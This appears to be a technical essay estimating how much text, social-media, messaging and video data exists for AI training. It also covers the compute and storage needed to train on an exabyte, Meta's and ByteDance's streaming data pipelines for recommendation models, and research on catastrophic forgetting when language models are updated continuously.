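Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the figure for the first model, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that its successor trained on a further 15 trillion tokens, some of them from images and other media. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives the exact figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. NVIDIA (2026) published the size for Nemotron. Tramel's *Synthetic pretraining tracker* gives the figures for OLMo and Trinity, and adds that Trinity's developers used models to generate over 8 trillion tokens for its dataset.

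If the largest datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024, they would have reached about 58 trillion in 2026. Some developers were ahead of that path in 2025, when Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion tokens, including images, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion. But none of the 2026 models in the table used more than 33 trillion. Llama 4 Scout's total is 2.2 times the 18 trillion tokens that Qwen2.5 used in 2024, which is growth of only about 1.5-fold a year when spread over the two years from 2024 to 2026.

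The leading American laboratories may well use more text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish token counts for their best models, and disclosure rules have not helped much. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), which the European Union requires, only ticks a box for "more than 10 trillions tokens". DeepSeek describes its sources only as public and licensed data. By the compute formula, training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of the estimate that Villalobos and colleagues cite for Google's Gemini Ultra of 2023. The disclosed models are therefore a poor guide to how much text the largest training runs use.

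Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) is the most useful check on the forecast because it reports both how much distinct text the company had and how much it used.

| Kind of data | Distinct tokens (trillions) | Tokens trained on (trillions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.17 |
| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
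| PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| General web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Other languages | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Total | 29.2 | 30.0 | 1.03 |

Microsoft left almost half of its general web text and nearly all of its non-English general text unused, while training on its mathematics data more than five times over. It chose these proportions by training several thousand small models on different mixtures and testing candidate mixtures on larger models. It was therefore short of mathematics but had more ordinary web text than it wanted, and a stream of social media posts would have added to that surplus.

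The model's size supports the same conclusion. Microsoft AI estimates that the compute-optimal ratio for its sparse designs is 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, and it trained MAI-Thinking-1 at about 860. However, if frontier models are sparse and need 100 to 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20, they use two to three times as much data for the same compute, and the data would run out about a year earlier than forecast.

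The supply also looks smaller than the forecast assumes. Microsoft's crawler collected about 1.2 trillion pages. Filters for adult content, policy violations and blocked sites reduced this to 794 billion, and removing exact copies left 423 billion. Removing near-copies left 190 billion, of which 73 billion were in English. A quality model then discarded the worst 70% of the English pages, and further rules left 4.6 billion for the general web collection, about 6% of the distinct English pages. Separate pipelines also picked out pages on science and code. Excluding code, the whole collection has about 22 trillion distinct tokens, less than half the forecast's lowest figure for usable text.

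These two departures from the forecast partly cancel out. Suppose that other developers' collections resemble Microsoft's and that repetition stretches 29 trillion tokens to between 88 trillion and 146 trillion. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from 40 trillion tokens in 2026 would exhaust that stock in 2027 or 2028. Growth of 1.5-fold a year would exhaust it in 2028 or 2029. Both estimates fall within the forecast's original range of 2026 to 2032.

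Microsoft's choices also suggest that the newest code would have added little to its model. It began training on the dataset in March 2026, with general web pages collected up to September 2025 and code only up to June 2025. Code made up more than half of the training mixture. Microsoft owns GitHub, where most of that code came from, so it could have added the missing nine months more easily than most companies.

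### Posts, messages and email

Social platforms hold a great deal of text that search engines don't index. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that each of Facebook's 3 billion users writes one post (averaging 60 tokens) and five comments (averaging 26 tokens each) a month. That is about 7 trillion tokens a year, which they round up to 10 trillion, or 100 trillion over a decade. They make similar estimates for Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, then divide each platform's text by its share of web traffic to estimate the total for all platforms. The results range from 140 trillion tokens, using Reddit, to 3,000 trillion, using Facebook, with a geometric mean of 760 trillion. They expect such estimates to be accurate only to within a factor of ten.

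Private messages amount to at least as much. Meta's apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020, and messages in one WhatsApp sample averaged 5.66 words. The team converts this to 4.5 tokens per message, or 165 trillion tokens a year. By the team's own ratio of 0.8 words per token, the average should be about 7 tokens, which would raise the total to roughly 260 trillion. Over several years, either rate adds up to around a quadrillion tokens. Email might add another 625 trillion a year, if a tenth of all emails are unique and these average 50 words.

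Adding the platforms and messaging apps to a generous estimate for the public web gives about 3 quadrillion tokens. This would delay running out of data by only about a year and a half, because demand is growing quickly. If each year's largest run uses 2.4 times as much data as the last, tripling the supply adds about 15 months at that rate, and slightly more if growth slows. The 3 quadrillion tokens would take up 12 PB of storage, or just over 1% of an exabyte.

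The delay would probably be shorter in practice, because posts and messages are poor training material. A six-word message has too little context to teach a model much about following an argument, and people constantly send each other the same few phrases. An experiment by Microsoft AI suggests that repetitive text becomes less useful as models grow. The company trained two models of the same size on about 20 trillion tokens each, using a science-heavy mixture for one and a code-heavy mixture for the other. The science-heavy model did better on science text at first, but the code-heavy model overtook it midway through training. Microsoft suspects the cause was two science sources with good but repetitive content, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. If repetition can make good science text less useful to a large model, it is likely to be a worse problem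 in chat logs.

### Photographs and video

Video is the only kind of human-made content on the web that reaches exabytes. People upload more than 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute. At 4 megabits a second, a single copy of ten years of uploads would take up about 4.7 EB, but new uploads add only about 1.3 PB a day. YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic, so if uploads are proportional to traffic, all platforms together receive about 19 PB a day and take nearly two months to gather an exabyte.

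To compare images with text, Villalobos and colleagues counted each image as about 30 tokens. They chose this value because it lies between an earlier study's minimum of about three and the hundreds of tokens, many of them redundant, that software often produces when preparing an image for a model. At one or two trillion photographs a year, ten years of photographs would amount to a few hundred trillion tokens, similar to the amount of text in Common Crawl.

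The paper counts each second of video as one image, also worth 30 tokens. It gives a total of 100 trillion tokens for ten years of YouTube, but its stated inputs multiply to about 284 trillion. Dividing that by YouTube's share of traffic gives about 4 quadrillion tokens for all web video, compared with 1.35 quadrillion in the paper. With the corrected figure, video would postpone data exhaustion by about two and a half years if demand kept growing at its past rate, longer than all the private text would.

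Nobody knows whether 30 tokens per second is the right number, and the total is proportional to it. If most of the useful information in a video is in the speech, a second is worth at most four or five tokens, and YouTube's ten years of video come to about 40 trillion. If a model can learn a lot from how things look and move, a second might be worth 300 tokens, and YouTube alone would provide nearly 3 quadrillion. At the team's value of 30, a language model can learn as much from 4.7 EB of video as from 1.1 PB of text, which is about 4,000 times smaller.

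Video is also much easier to produce than text. Manufacturers made about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded for a year, they would capture over a thousand times as many seconds of video as the web now holds. This is the strongest argument for using device data, but much of that footage would resemble the empty corridors and parked cars that camera owners already delete, whereas people upload video they think is worth sharing.

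### Who may train on it

Not every developer has the right or the means to use text that is online. Villalobos and colleagues call training on private messages a "grave violation" of privacy, since people wrote them with no thought of AI, and expect legal challenges to any company that tries it. Platforms have instead begun with public posts. In May 2025, Meta started training on the public posts and comments of adults in the European Union, but not on their private messages. Users could object by filling in a form, and a German court refused a consumer group's request to stop the training. That November, LinkedIn extended AI training to the profiles and posts of European members who hadn't opted out, and it also excluded private messages.

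Microsoft says it used its customers' conversations for a narrower purpose, as a source of prompts for post-training MAI-Thinking-1. It took the prompts from consumer users of its Copilot chatbot who had not opted out, removed identifying details, and had the model write its own answers. The conversations were valuable because they showed what people ask for, which a company can learn from a small sample.

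Ownership is the harder obstacle to combining the world's text into a single stream. Platforms increasingly reserve their users' writing for themselves or sell it. X trains its Grok models on users' posts, and in 2025 it barred outside developers from training models on those posts. Reddit licensed its forums to Google in 2024, for a reported $60 million a year, and sued Anthropic the following year for allegedly taking its content without a licence. No developer can use the text from every platform, although the largest developers can each use text from their own.

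Websites are also restricting AI crawlers. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should avoid. Crawlers can ignore the file, but many developers respect it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) examined 14,000 websites behind common training datasets. In one year, new robots.txt restrictions covered about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used dataset, but over 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The restrictions therefore reduce the supply of fresh text, which a real-time system would need most, faster than the supply of old text. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

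This problem is more severe in China. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese accounts for 1.3% of web content, against nearly half for English, and that WeChat and Douyin do not share their data with outside developers. The 1.3% probably understates the supply of Chinese text, since the firm behind the figure counts websites rather than words, and Microsoft found that a substantial share of the sites that gave it the most text were in China or Japan. DeepSeek also assembled 33 trillion tokens, though as far as outsiders can tell, most were not in Chinese.

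In June 2026, China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, farming and several other fields. China produces over 50 ZB of data a year and its government can compel companies to share data, yet it has chosen to pay for checked datasets on particular subjects. This is consistent with Microsoft's experience that general web data was plentiful but good mathematical material was scarce.

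### Machine-written text

Since about 2023, language models have produced a growing share of what appears online. OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, according to figures that Villalobos and colleagues cite. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, close to the low estimate for all the usable text on the web. Volumes have grown since then. In 2025, models in China processed 21.1 quadrillion tokens, about forty times the text on the indexed web. Much of that was input or hidden reasoning, and people publish only a small part of the output, though that part is still a significant amount of text.

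Developers who train on model-written text usually want to select and check it themselves, so they try to exclude unlabelled model output found on the web. Microsoft AI scored its crawled pages with a detector, had people inspect suspicious sites, and dropped those with large amounts of generated text. The Decoder reports that DeepSeek filtered out "batched auto-generated and templated content". No detector is reliable on short passages, and the newest pages have the highest proportion of generated text, so a developer looking for human writing must filter a new crawl more heavily than one from 2022.

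## The computing power and storage needed to train on an exabyte

All the text on public web pages, social platforms and messaging apps would fill about 12 PB, so no developer could collect an exabyte of it. People who argue for streaming count data in bytes, but the computing power needed to train on an exabyte differs by a factor of thousands from one kind of data to another.

### The compute for an exabyte of text

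At four bytes a token, an exabyte of text holds 2.5 × 10^17 tokens. Suppose that a model uses 10^12 parameters (a trillion) for each token. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass over the data takes:

6 × 10^12 × 2.5 × 10^17 = 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP

The largest training run with a public compute estimate produced GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Our World in Data reports Epoch AI's estimate that the run took about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Training on the exabyte would take 1,600 times as much compute. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate, so someone may have done a larger run, but surely not one a thousand times larger.

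A trillion active parameters is a reasonable guess for a model of this class. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-6 Astra, but the best size for its training compute would be 2.8 trillion parameters if the optimal ratio is 20 tokens per parameter, or 0.9 trillion if the ratio is 200, the upper end of Microsoft AI's estimate for sparse models.

With the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra, a developer could train a trillion-parameter model on about 157 trillion tokens, or 630 TB of text, which is 0.06% of an exabyte. To train on the whole exabyte with the same compute, the developer would have to shrink the model to about 630 million parameters, less than half the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

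If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP in the spring of 2031. That date is probably too early. According to Epoch AI, longer training times have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

Even then, a developer would have better uses for the compute than training on an exabyte of text. A trillion-parameter model trained on 2.5 × 10^17 tokens would have 250,000 tokens per parameter. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the same 1.5 × 10^30 FLOP should go to a much larger model trained on only 2.2 quadrillion tokens, or 9 PB. At 200 tokens per parameter, the training data would take up 28 PB. Training on all the text that exists, which is 12 PB, is a more realistic target. For a trillion-parameter model, that would take 19 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra, which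 would be available in less than two years at the current rate of growth.

The better argument for streaming is that developers don't need to wait for enough compute to train on the whole exabyte. They could run a small model over all of it and train only on what that model selects. A filter with 100 million parameters needs two operations per parameter for each token, so it could read an exabyte of text for 5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about 5% of the compute of GPT-6 Astra, which makes filtering at this scale feasible. But filtering would improve the final model only if the exabyte contained better material than the developer already had, and the developer would still train on less than a thousandth of the exabyte.

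### The compute for an exabyte of video

Before a language model can process video, software must pick out frames, divide each frame into patches and convert the patches into tokens. The developer decides how many frames to use and how finely to divide them, and these choices largely determine how much computing power is needed.

Google's documentation says its Gemini 2.5 models sample video at one frame a second by default. Each frame becomes 258 tokens and each second of sound becomes 32, or about 300 tokens a second in total. These settings apply to video that users submit, and Google may use others in training, but they show how much detail a model needs to answer questions about a clip. At 4 megabits a second, the rate assumed earlier for surveillance cameras and YouTube, a second of video takes up 500,000 bytes, or about 1,700 bytes per token.

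Nvidia trained its Cosmos models on 20 million hours of video, or about 9 quadrillion tokens, according to *AI*, an investor's newsletter post (Parekh, 2026). That is 125,000 tokens for each second of video, over 400 times the Gemini rate. Cosmos probably uses more tokens because it generates video, so its tokens have to preserve enough detail to rebuild each frame. For video at 4 megabits a second, a Cosmos token represents about four bytes, the same as a token of English text.

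The 9 quadrillion tokens are probably a count of the footage that Nvidia collected, not of what the models trained on. According to Nvidia's technical report on Cosmos, the largest model has 14 billion parameters, and the company trained the whole family on 10,000 H100 chips in three months. Those chips could perform about 3 × 10^25 useful operations in that time, but a single pass over 9 quadrillion tokens by the largest model would have taken 25 times as many operations. The report also describes how Nvidia cut the footage into clips and filtered them. Even a company that makes its own chips did not have the computing power to train on all its video at this level of detail.

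The table gives the requirements for training a model with a trillion active parameters on one exabyte. The last row uses a rate of 30 tokens a second, which Villalobos and colleagues assumed rather than took from a real system.

| Data | Bytes per token | Tokens in an exabyte | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 4 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^30 | 1,600 |
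| Video, 125,000 tokens a second (Cosmos) | 4 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 1.5 × 10^30 | 1,600 |
| Video, 300 tokens a second (Gemini 2.5) | 1,700 | 6 × 10^14 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 4 |
| Video, 30 tokens a second | 17,000 | 6 × 10^13 | 3.6 × 10^26 | 0.4 |

Training compute depends on the number of tokens, not on file size, which varies with the format. If a camera records the same scene in 4K at 25 megabits a second, the files are six times as large, but at 300 tokens a second the model still receives the same number of tokens. An exabyte of the larger files would take a sixth as much compute to train on, because it would contain a sixth as many hours of video.

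The settings that use less compute do so by discarding information. Sampling ordinary video at one frame a second drops at least 23 of every 24 frames. This loss matters little for a lecture but a great deal for learning how a glass falls off a table, which is the sort of knowledge proponents hope to get from video.

At the Gemini rate, training on an exabyte of video is feasible. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. If one developer had the whole site and each H100 equivalent performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the chip's peak, a trillion-parameter model could complete one pass over an exabyte of video in about ten weeks. One pass over an exabyte of text would take 79 years.

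Keeping up with an exabyte of video every day would take about 70 such sites, but keeping up with the video people actually upload would take far less compute. YouTube receives about 30,000 seconds of video each second, or 9 million tokens per second at the Gemini rate. About 135,000 H100 chips could train a trillion-parameter model on all of it as it arrived. Over a year, this would use less than twice the compute of GPT-6 Astra. Both the compute and the data are within Google's reach, so it could train on the whole YouTube stream if it expected that to be the best use of the chips.

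### How quickly a training cluster reads

Storing an exabyte is expensive for a university but not for a large AI developer. It takes about 33,000 hard drives of 30 TB each. At around $20 a terabyte, roughly the price in 2025, the drives for one copy cost $20 million. They draw about a third of a megawatt. Servers, spare copies and networking would make both the cost and the power draw a few times larger. By comparison, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs billions of dollars and draws well over 100 megawatts.

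A cluster of that size trained GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs", as PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10^19 in total. A trillion-parameter model requires 6 × 10^12 operations per token, so the cluster reads:

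4 × 10^19 ÷ (6 × 10^12) ≈ 6.7 million tokens a second ≈ 27 MB a second

Each H100 processes 67 tokens, or 267 bytes, a second. The newer chips that OpenAI used are about two and a half times as fast, which would raise the cluster's total to about 67 MB a second. One modern hard drive reads sequential data at about 250 MB a second, several times what the whole cluster needs.

The 33,000 drives holding the exabyte could together read all of it in about 33 hours. If the data were text, though, the 100,000 chips at H100 speed would take almost 1,200 years to train on it. If it were video, at 300 tokens per second of footage, they would read about 11 GB a second and finish in just under three years. A storage system with one rack of flash drives can supply data at that rate.

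A smaller model processes text faster because each token takes fewer operations. With 10 billion active parameters, the same cluster would process 2.7 GB of text a second. The chips would still do so much arithmetic for each byte that the demands on storage would stay low.

### Recommendation models

Facebook and Instagram depend on models that predict whether a person will click on, watch or like an item. These models do very little arithmetic for each byte they read, so they place the opposite demands on a data centre. The best public description is *Understanding Data Storage and Ingestion for Large-Scale Deep Recommendation Model Training* (Zhao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021). At the time, recommendation models used most of the machine-learning training capacity in Meta's data centres.

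The largest of these recommendation models had over 12 trillion parameters, but most parameters in a model of this type are in lookup tables, with an entry for each page, video or other item. Each training example uses only the entries it refers to and a comparatively small neural network, so the rule of six operations per parameter doesn't apply. Zhao and colleagues put the total training compute of a modern recommendation model at about 10^21 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

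Each example is large because it records a recommendation the company made, what the user did next, and hundreds or thousands of facts, called features, about the user and the item. Across three of Meta's most widely used models, a machine with eight GPUs read between 4.69 and 16.5 GB of prepared data a second. That is 0.6 to 2 GB per chip, or two to eight million times as much as a chip reads when training the trillion-parameter text model.

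Meta stored exabytes of such data and delivered tens of terabytes a second to its training jobs, so it was already moving about an exabyte a day, or more, inside its own data centres. Each job read much less. Zhao and colleagues list these sizes for the three models, and the last column is the product of the middle two.

| Model | Whole dataset (PB) | Dates used by one large job (PB) | Share of those bytes read | Data read (PB) |
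|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM1 | 13.45 | 11.95 | 37% | 4.4 |
| RM2 | 29.18 | 25.94 | 34% | 8.8 |
| RM3 | 2.93 | 1.95 | 21% | 0.4 |

Even the largest of these jobs read less than 1% of an exabyte. The exabytes and the tens of terabytes a second are totals across hundreds of models and thousands of jobs, which often read the same data. For RM1 and RM2, under 40% of the stored bytes accounted for 80% of the reading. Engineers also kept much data that few jobs used. They created 14,614 features for RM1 in six months, and half a year later only 1,650 were in active use. The company accepted the storage cost because it wanted engineers free to experiment.

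Zhao and colleagues also report that, for these models, "production training jobs are not constrained by the amount of data" and that computing capacity limits how many examples a job can use. A job reached its target accuracy within one pass over the data or less. Meta had more fresh data for this purpose than almost any other company, but it was short of compute.

### What caused the stalls, and how Meta removed them

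Before a recommendation model can use a stored record, a computer has to decrypt and decompress it, pick out the features that the job needs, and convert them into arrays of numbers. Deriving some features from others takes about three quarters of the processing time spent transforming the data. Language-model developers can convert text into tokens once, before training starts, and store the result. But at Meta, engineers changed the features so often that each job prepared its data during training.

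Zhao and colleagues ran a training job for RM1 on a machine that also had to prepare the data itself, using eight GPUs and two 28-core CPUs. The GPUs spent 56% of their time waiting for data. The CPUs were at 92% of capacity, so the delay came from too little CPU power to prepare the data, rather than from slow disks. The test demonstrated the setup Meta was replacing, so the 56% figure doesn't show how much time Meta's production jobs were losing.

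The replacement, called the Data PreProcessing Service, moved the work to separate servers. A coordinating program divides the dataset into blocks of rows and assigns them to these servers, called workers. Each worker reads its block, prepares the examples and holds a few finished batches in memory for the training machines. The coordinator adds workers when the supply of batches runs low and removes some when workers are idle. Workers store nothing permanently, so when one fails, another can take over its block. Zhao and colleagues report that the service eliminated the stalls.

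Each eight-GPU training machine needed between 9 and 55 worker servers to prepare its data, depending on the model, so a job on 1,000 GPUs could occupy nearly 7,000 of them. Receiving the prepared data took up to 40% of the training machine's processor time. For some models, storage and preparation together used more power than the GPUs. Because a data centre has a fixed supply of power, storing and preparing data leaves less for training.

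Hard drives added to the problem because they were too slow. Enough drives to hold three copies of every dataset would have provided less than an eighth of the read speed the jobs required, so Meta had to install far more drives than it needed for capacity. Flash drives delivered over three times as many reads per watt but held only 9% as much data per watt, so moving everything to flash would have created a shortage of storage space instead.

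Much of the improvement came from rearranging files. Meta first changed the files to store each feature separately, so that a job could skip those it didn't use. This doubled the speed of the workers but cut the speed of the storage system by 97%, because the drives kept jumping between pieces of about 20 kilobytes. The engineers then made the drives read neighbouring pieces together, moved popular features next to each other, and enlarged the blocks of rows in each file. Together, these changes made storage 2.4 times as fast as at the start. Along with some changes to the workers' own software, they made the workers 2.9 times as fast.

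Dataset sizes had doubled in two years and the rate of data delivery had quadrupled. Zhao and colleagues expected each training machine to need 3.5 times as much data within another two years. They warned that storage and data preparation systems would severely limit training unless they improved at a comparable pace. The warning was credible for recommendation models, but it does not apply to language models trained on text, which need far more arithmetic per byte.

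### Meta's redesigned storage

Four years later, storage was still causing stalls. In July 2026 Meta described how it had rebuilt its storage system for large files, which by then also held training data for language models. Judging by Meta's account, the stalls seem to have come more from delays and sudden bursts than from the total volume of data. Any storage system should be able to handle a few tens of megabytes of text a second.

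Delays matter because the chips in a training run work in sync. Each chip processes its own batch of data, and at regular intervals all of them exchange results before any can continue. If one batch arrives late, every chip waits. If each of 100,000 chips has a one-in-100,000 chance of a late batch at any step, at least one batch will be late in 63% of steps. Software reduces the risk by fetching the next batch while the chip processes the current one, so a read causes a stall only if it takes longer than the processing.

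Meta's old storage system was prone to such delays. It had grown in layers over many years and had to look up records in three of them to find a file. The records were sometimes in another part of the world, and the lookups could take hundreds of milliseconds in total. That was tolerable when the files were photographs on slow hard drives, but AI jobs read from flash drives that respond in a few milliseconds. After the lookups, an intermediate server passed the data on, an extra step that used power.

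The company combined the records into a single index that needs one lookup for each piece of a file. Training machines now fetch data directly from the storage servers, and each region with GPUs has its own copy of the system. When a storage server is slow to respond, the training machine sends the same request to another one and uses whichever answer comes first.

Bursts of traffic are the other cause. Training jobs regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's state, so that they can resume after a failure. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion total parameters takes up about 14 TB because it includes several working values for each parameter. The cluster in the earlier calculation would need six days to read that much text. Saving checkpoints, and loading them when machines restart, can therefore produce far more traffic than reading the training data, and all of it arrives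 at once. Meta's software now adjusts how many transfers each machine makes in parallel when the network becomes congested.

Meta also uses spare memory in the GPU machines as a shared cache, which temporarily stores files that many machines need at the same time. On average, the cache serves 80% of requests, and the rest go to the storage system. Some of the requests it serves are for model weights rather than training data. The cache also depends on repeated use, so it would help little with streamed data used once to train one model. Meta's results therefore come from conditions that favour stored datasets, and a system for training on fresh streams would need more capacity behind the cache.

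Meta says that with these changes, the system can serve AI workloads "without causing GPU stalls". It doesn't publish the share of time its GPUs lost before or after the changes, and it still plans to work on saving checkpoints without stalls at even larger scale. The claim is plausible for the job sizes Meta now runs, and it fits the earlier history, in which Meta found specific causes for its stalls and removed them with better software and more servers.

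The second half of the redesign addressed the time researchers spent waiting for data. GPUs are spread over several regions, and jobs run best when the data is nearby. Researchers used to choose a region, copy the dataset there and wait, sometimes for hours, before starting a job. If they changed the dataset, they had to copy it again. The delay mattered little for a training run that lasted months, but the vast majority of jobs are much smaller.

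With the new method, the researcher stores the dataset once and starts the job anywhere. The job reads its first batches from wherever the data is, while the software copies what it will need over the next few minutes to flash drives in the job's region. That data then moves to the flash drives and memory of the GPU machines. The permanent copy stays on hard drives. Jobs may run a little slower at times, but researchers accept this in return for starting sooner. Meta still offers the old method for those who want the best performance.

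### What slow delivery costs

A stall delays training without changing the data or the calculation, so a model given the same data in the same order ends up essentially the same as it would have without stalls, only later. Slow data delivery limits capability when it reduces how much computation a developer can complete with the available time and money, so its effect can be measured in compute.

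In the demonstration by Zhao and colleagues, chips spent 56% of their time waiting. Without the stalls, they would have completed 2.3 times as much work. The compute used in the largest training runs grows by that factor in about six months. A stall rate of 10% is equivalent to losing less than four weeks of growth. Losses of this size are well worth reducing when a cluster costs billions of dollars, but they are too small to be a barrier to AI progress.

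Storage would seriously constrain training on video only for models much smaller than a trillion parameters, or for systems that take far fewer tokens from each second of video than Gemini does. If all of Colossus 2 trained a trillion-parameter model on video at the Gemini rate, it would read about 170 GB a second, around 1% of what Meta was already delivering to its recommendation models in 2022. Video could still be harder to deliver than text, because it requires hundreds of times as many bytes per token and storage has not matched the growth in AI chips' speed, which Meta puts at roughly threefold every two years.

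The effect on research is harder to quantify and may be larger. Developers choose their data and methods by running many small experiments, as Microsoft did to decide on its mix of training text. If copying the data takes three hours and the experiment takes six, a researcher who runs experiments one after another could complete 50% more of them without the wait. Better methods then make every later model more capable. But each additional experiment also needs chips, and Meta describes its GPUs as scarce, so researchers may spend some of the saved time waiting for a free machine.

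## Updating a model continuously as data arrives

Recommendation models, which choose posts, videos and advertisements, can already train on what users did a few minutes ago. Companies that run these models still train their language models in separate runs, months apart. They know how to build the streaming machinery, so they must have another reason for not using it for language models.

### From a click to an updated model

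Zhao and colleagues describe how Meta turns recommendation decisions into training data. Suppose a user opens a video app and the system considers showing a clip about baking. Software gathers the features of the user and the clip, and a model predicts whether the user will watch. The system logs the features at that moment, because features looked up later could include the outcome the model was supposed to predict. For example, if a model was predicting whether a user would like a page, the user's list of liked pages might by then include that page.

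If the app shows the clip, it also logs what the user does next. The two logs arrive separately, and a streaming program joins them into a labelled example, with the features from one and the outcome from the other as the label. Meta sends these examples to streams that update the models in use, and collects them into hourly or daily datasets for training new versions.

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the rest of the path at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Every request has a unique key, so the joining program can pair features with actions even when they arrive out of order. Because a user may buy a product days after seeing it, the program moves features that have waited a long time from memory to disk. A training machine then reads each finished example directly from a queue, compares the model's prediction with the label and adjusts the parameters.

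This machine trains a different copy of the model from the one that serves users, so the last step is to transfer the changes to the serving copy. The models take up several terabytes, too much to copy every minute. But only a small fraction of the entries in their lookup tables change in that time, and Monolith sends only those. If 100,000 entries of about 4 KB each have changed, the update is 400 MB. The neural network that combines the entries changes more slowly, and ByteDance transfers it once a day, when traffic is low.

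### How much faster updates help

To measure the benefit, Liu and colleagues used a public dataset of seven days of ad clicks. They trained a model on the first five days, then worked through the last two in order, testing the model on each new slice of data before training it on that slice. They scored its predictions by AUC, the probability that the model ranks an ad that a user clicked above one that a user ignored. Random guessing would score 50%.

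| Time between updates | AUC with updates | AUC without updates | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% | 0.37 |

Updating every five hours gave about two thirds of the gain from updating every half hour. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, online training raised AUC by 14% to 18% over a batch-trained model on each of seven days, far more than on the public data. Liu and colleagues don't say how old the batch-trained model was. If ByteDance had last trained it weeks earlier, the gain would look larger than if it had done so the night before.

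Although ByteDance's model needs recent data, it can lose some of the stream with little effect on quality. ByteDance backs up its training machines only once a day, so a machine that fails loses up to a day of updates. With 1,000 machines, 15 million daily users and the failure rate ByteDance assumes, the model loses one day's feedback from 15,000 users every ten days. The engineers had expected to need more frequent backups, but found that daily backups caused almost no loss of quality.

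Streaming works well here because every display eventually produces a label with no extra work, and because tastes can change within hours. A clip posted this morning has no entry in the lookup table until the system starts to handle it, and the entry for last month's news clip is no longer much use. Monolith deletes entries that have been inactive for a set period, so some forgetting is deliberate. The tables also keep most updates separate, since training on one user's clicks leaves other users' entries unchanged.

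### Why language models forget

A language model uses many of the same parameters to process text on very different subjects. Training on new text therefore also changes the parameters that store older knowledge, and the model can lose skills. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested continuous updating on 114 monthly Common Crawl snapshots of the web, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then updated it with about 2.9 billion tokens for each later one, for a total of 440 billion. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch with data cutoffs roughly two years apart, each on all the snapshots up to its cutoff. They mainly measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

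When each update used only the new month's text, the model predicted that month well but became worse at predicting earlier ones. Its perplexity on older snapshots, averaged over all the updates, was 8.5% higher than that of the last of the seven models, which had trained on every snapshot.

The standard remedy is replay, which means mixing older data into each update. Li and colleagues gave half of each update to the new month and spread the rest over all earlier months. They also made smaller adjustments to the parameters in later updates. The resulting model matched the last retrained model's perplexity on old snapshots and did better on current text than the series of seven retrained models. Training those seven took 2.6 times as much compute.

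The comparison favours the updated model somewhat, because the latest retrained model was often a year or more out of date. When Li and colleagues compared models trained up to the same date on the same number of tokens, those trained from scratch were still better. Updating therefore keeps a model current with little compute, but leaves it slightly worse than retraining from scratch would.

Forgetting varied by subject. Early snapshots contain most of the useful text about NumPy, an old software library. Without replay, models improved on its documentation until 2016 and then got worse. Replay hurt performance on PyTorch, a library released in 2016, because it filled the updates with pages older than the library. Replay also helped on mathematics questions but hurt on programming questions from Stack Overflow. Models retained facts from Wikipedia fairly well without replay, probably because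 later snapshots repeat them.

Replay requires keeping old data, which is a problem for developers who hope to train on exabyte streams too large to store. Keeping a sample may be enough, since *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of old data substantially reduces forgetting.

Some methods reduce forgetting without using old data. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of the forgetting to the numbers a model uses to score each possible next token. The damage was concentrated in the scores for tokens that rarely appear in the new text. A small change to the training algorithm prevented 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven settings where training was stable, with models of up to 12 billion parameters. Repairing the affected numbers after training recovered less than 5%, so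 the change has to be in place during training.

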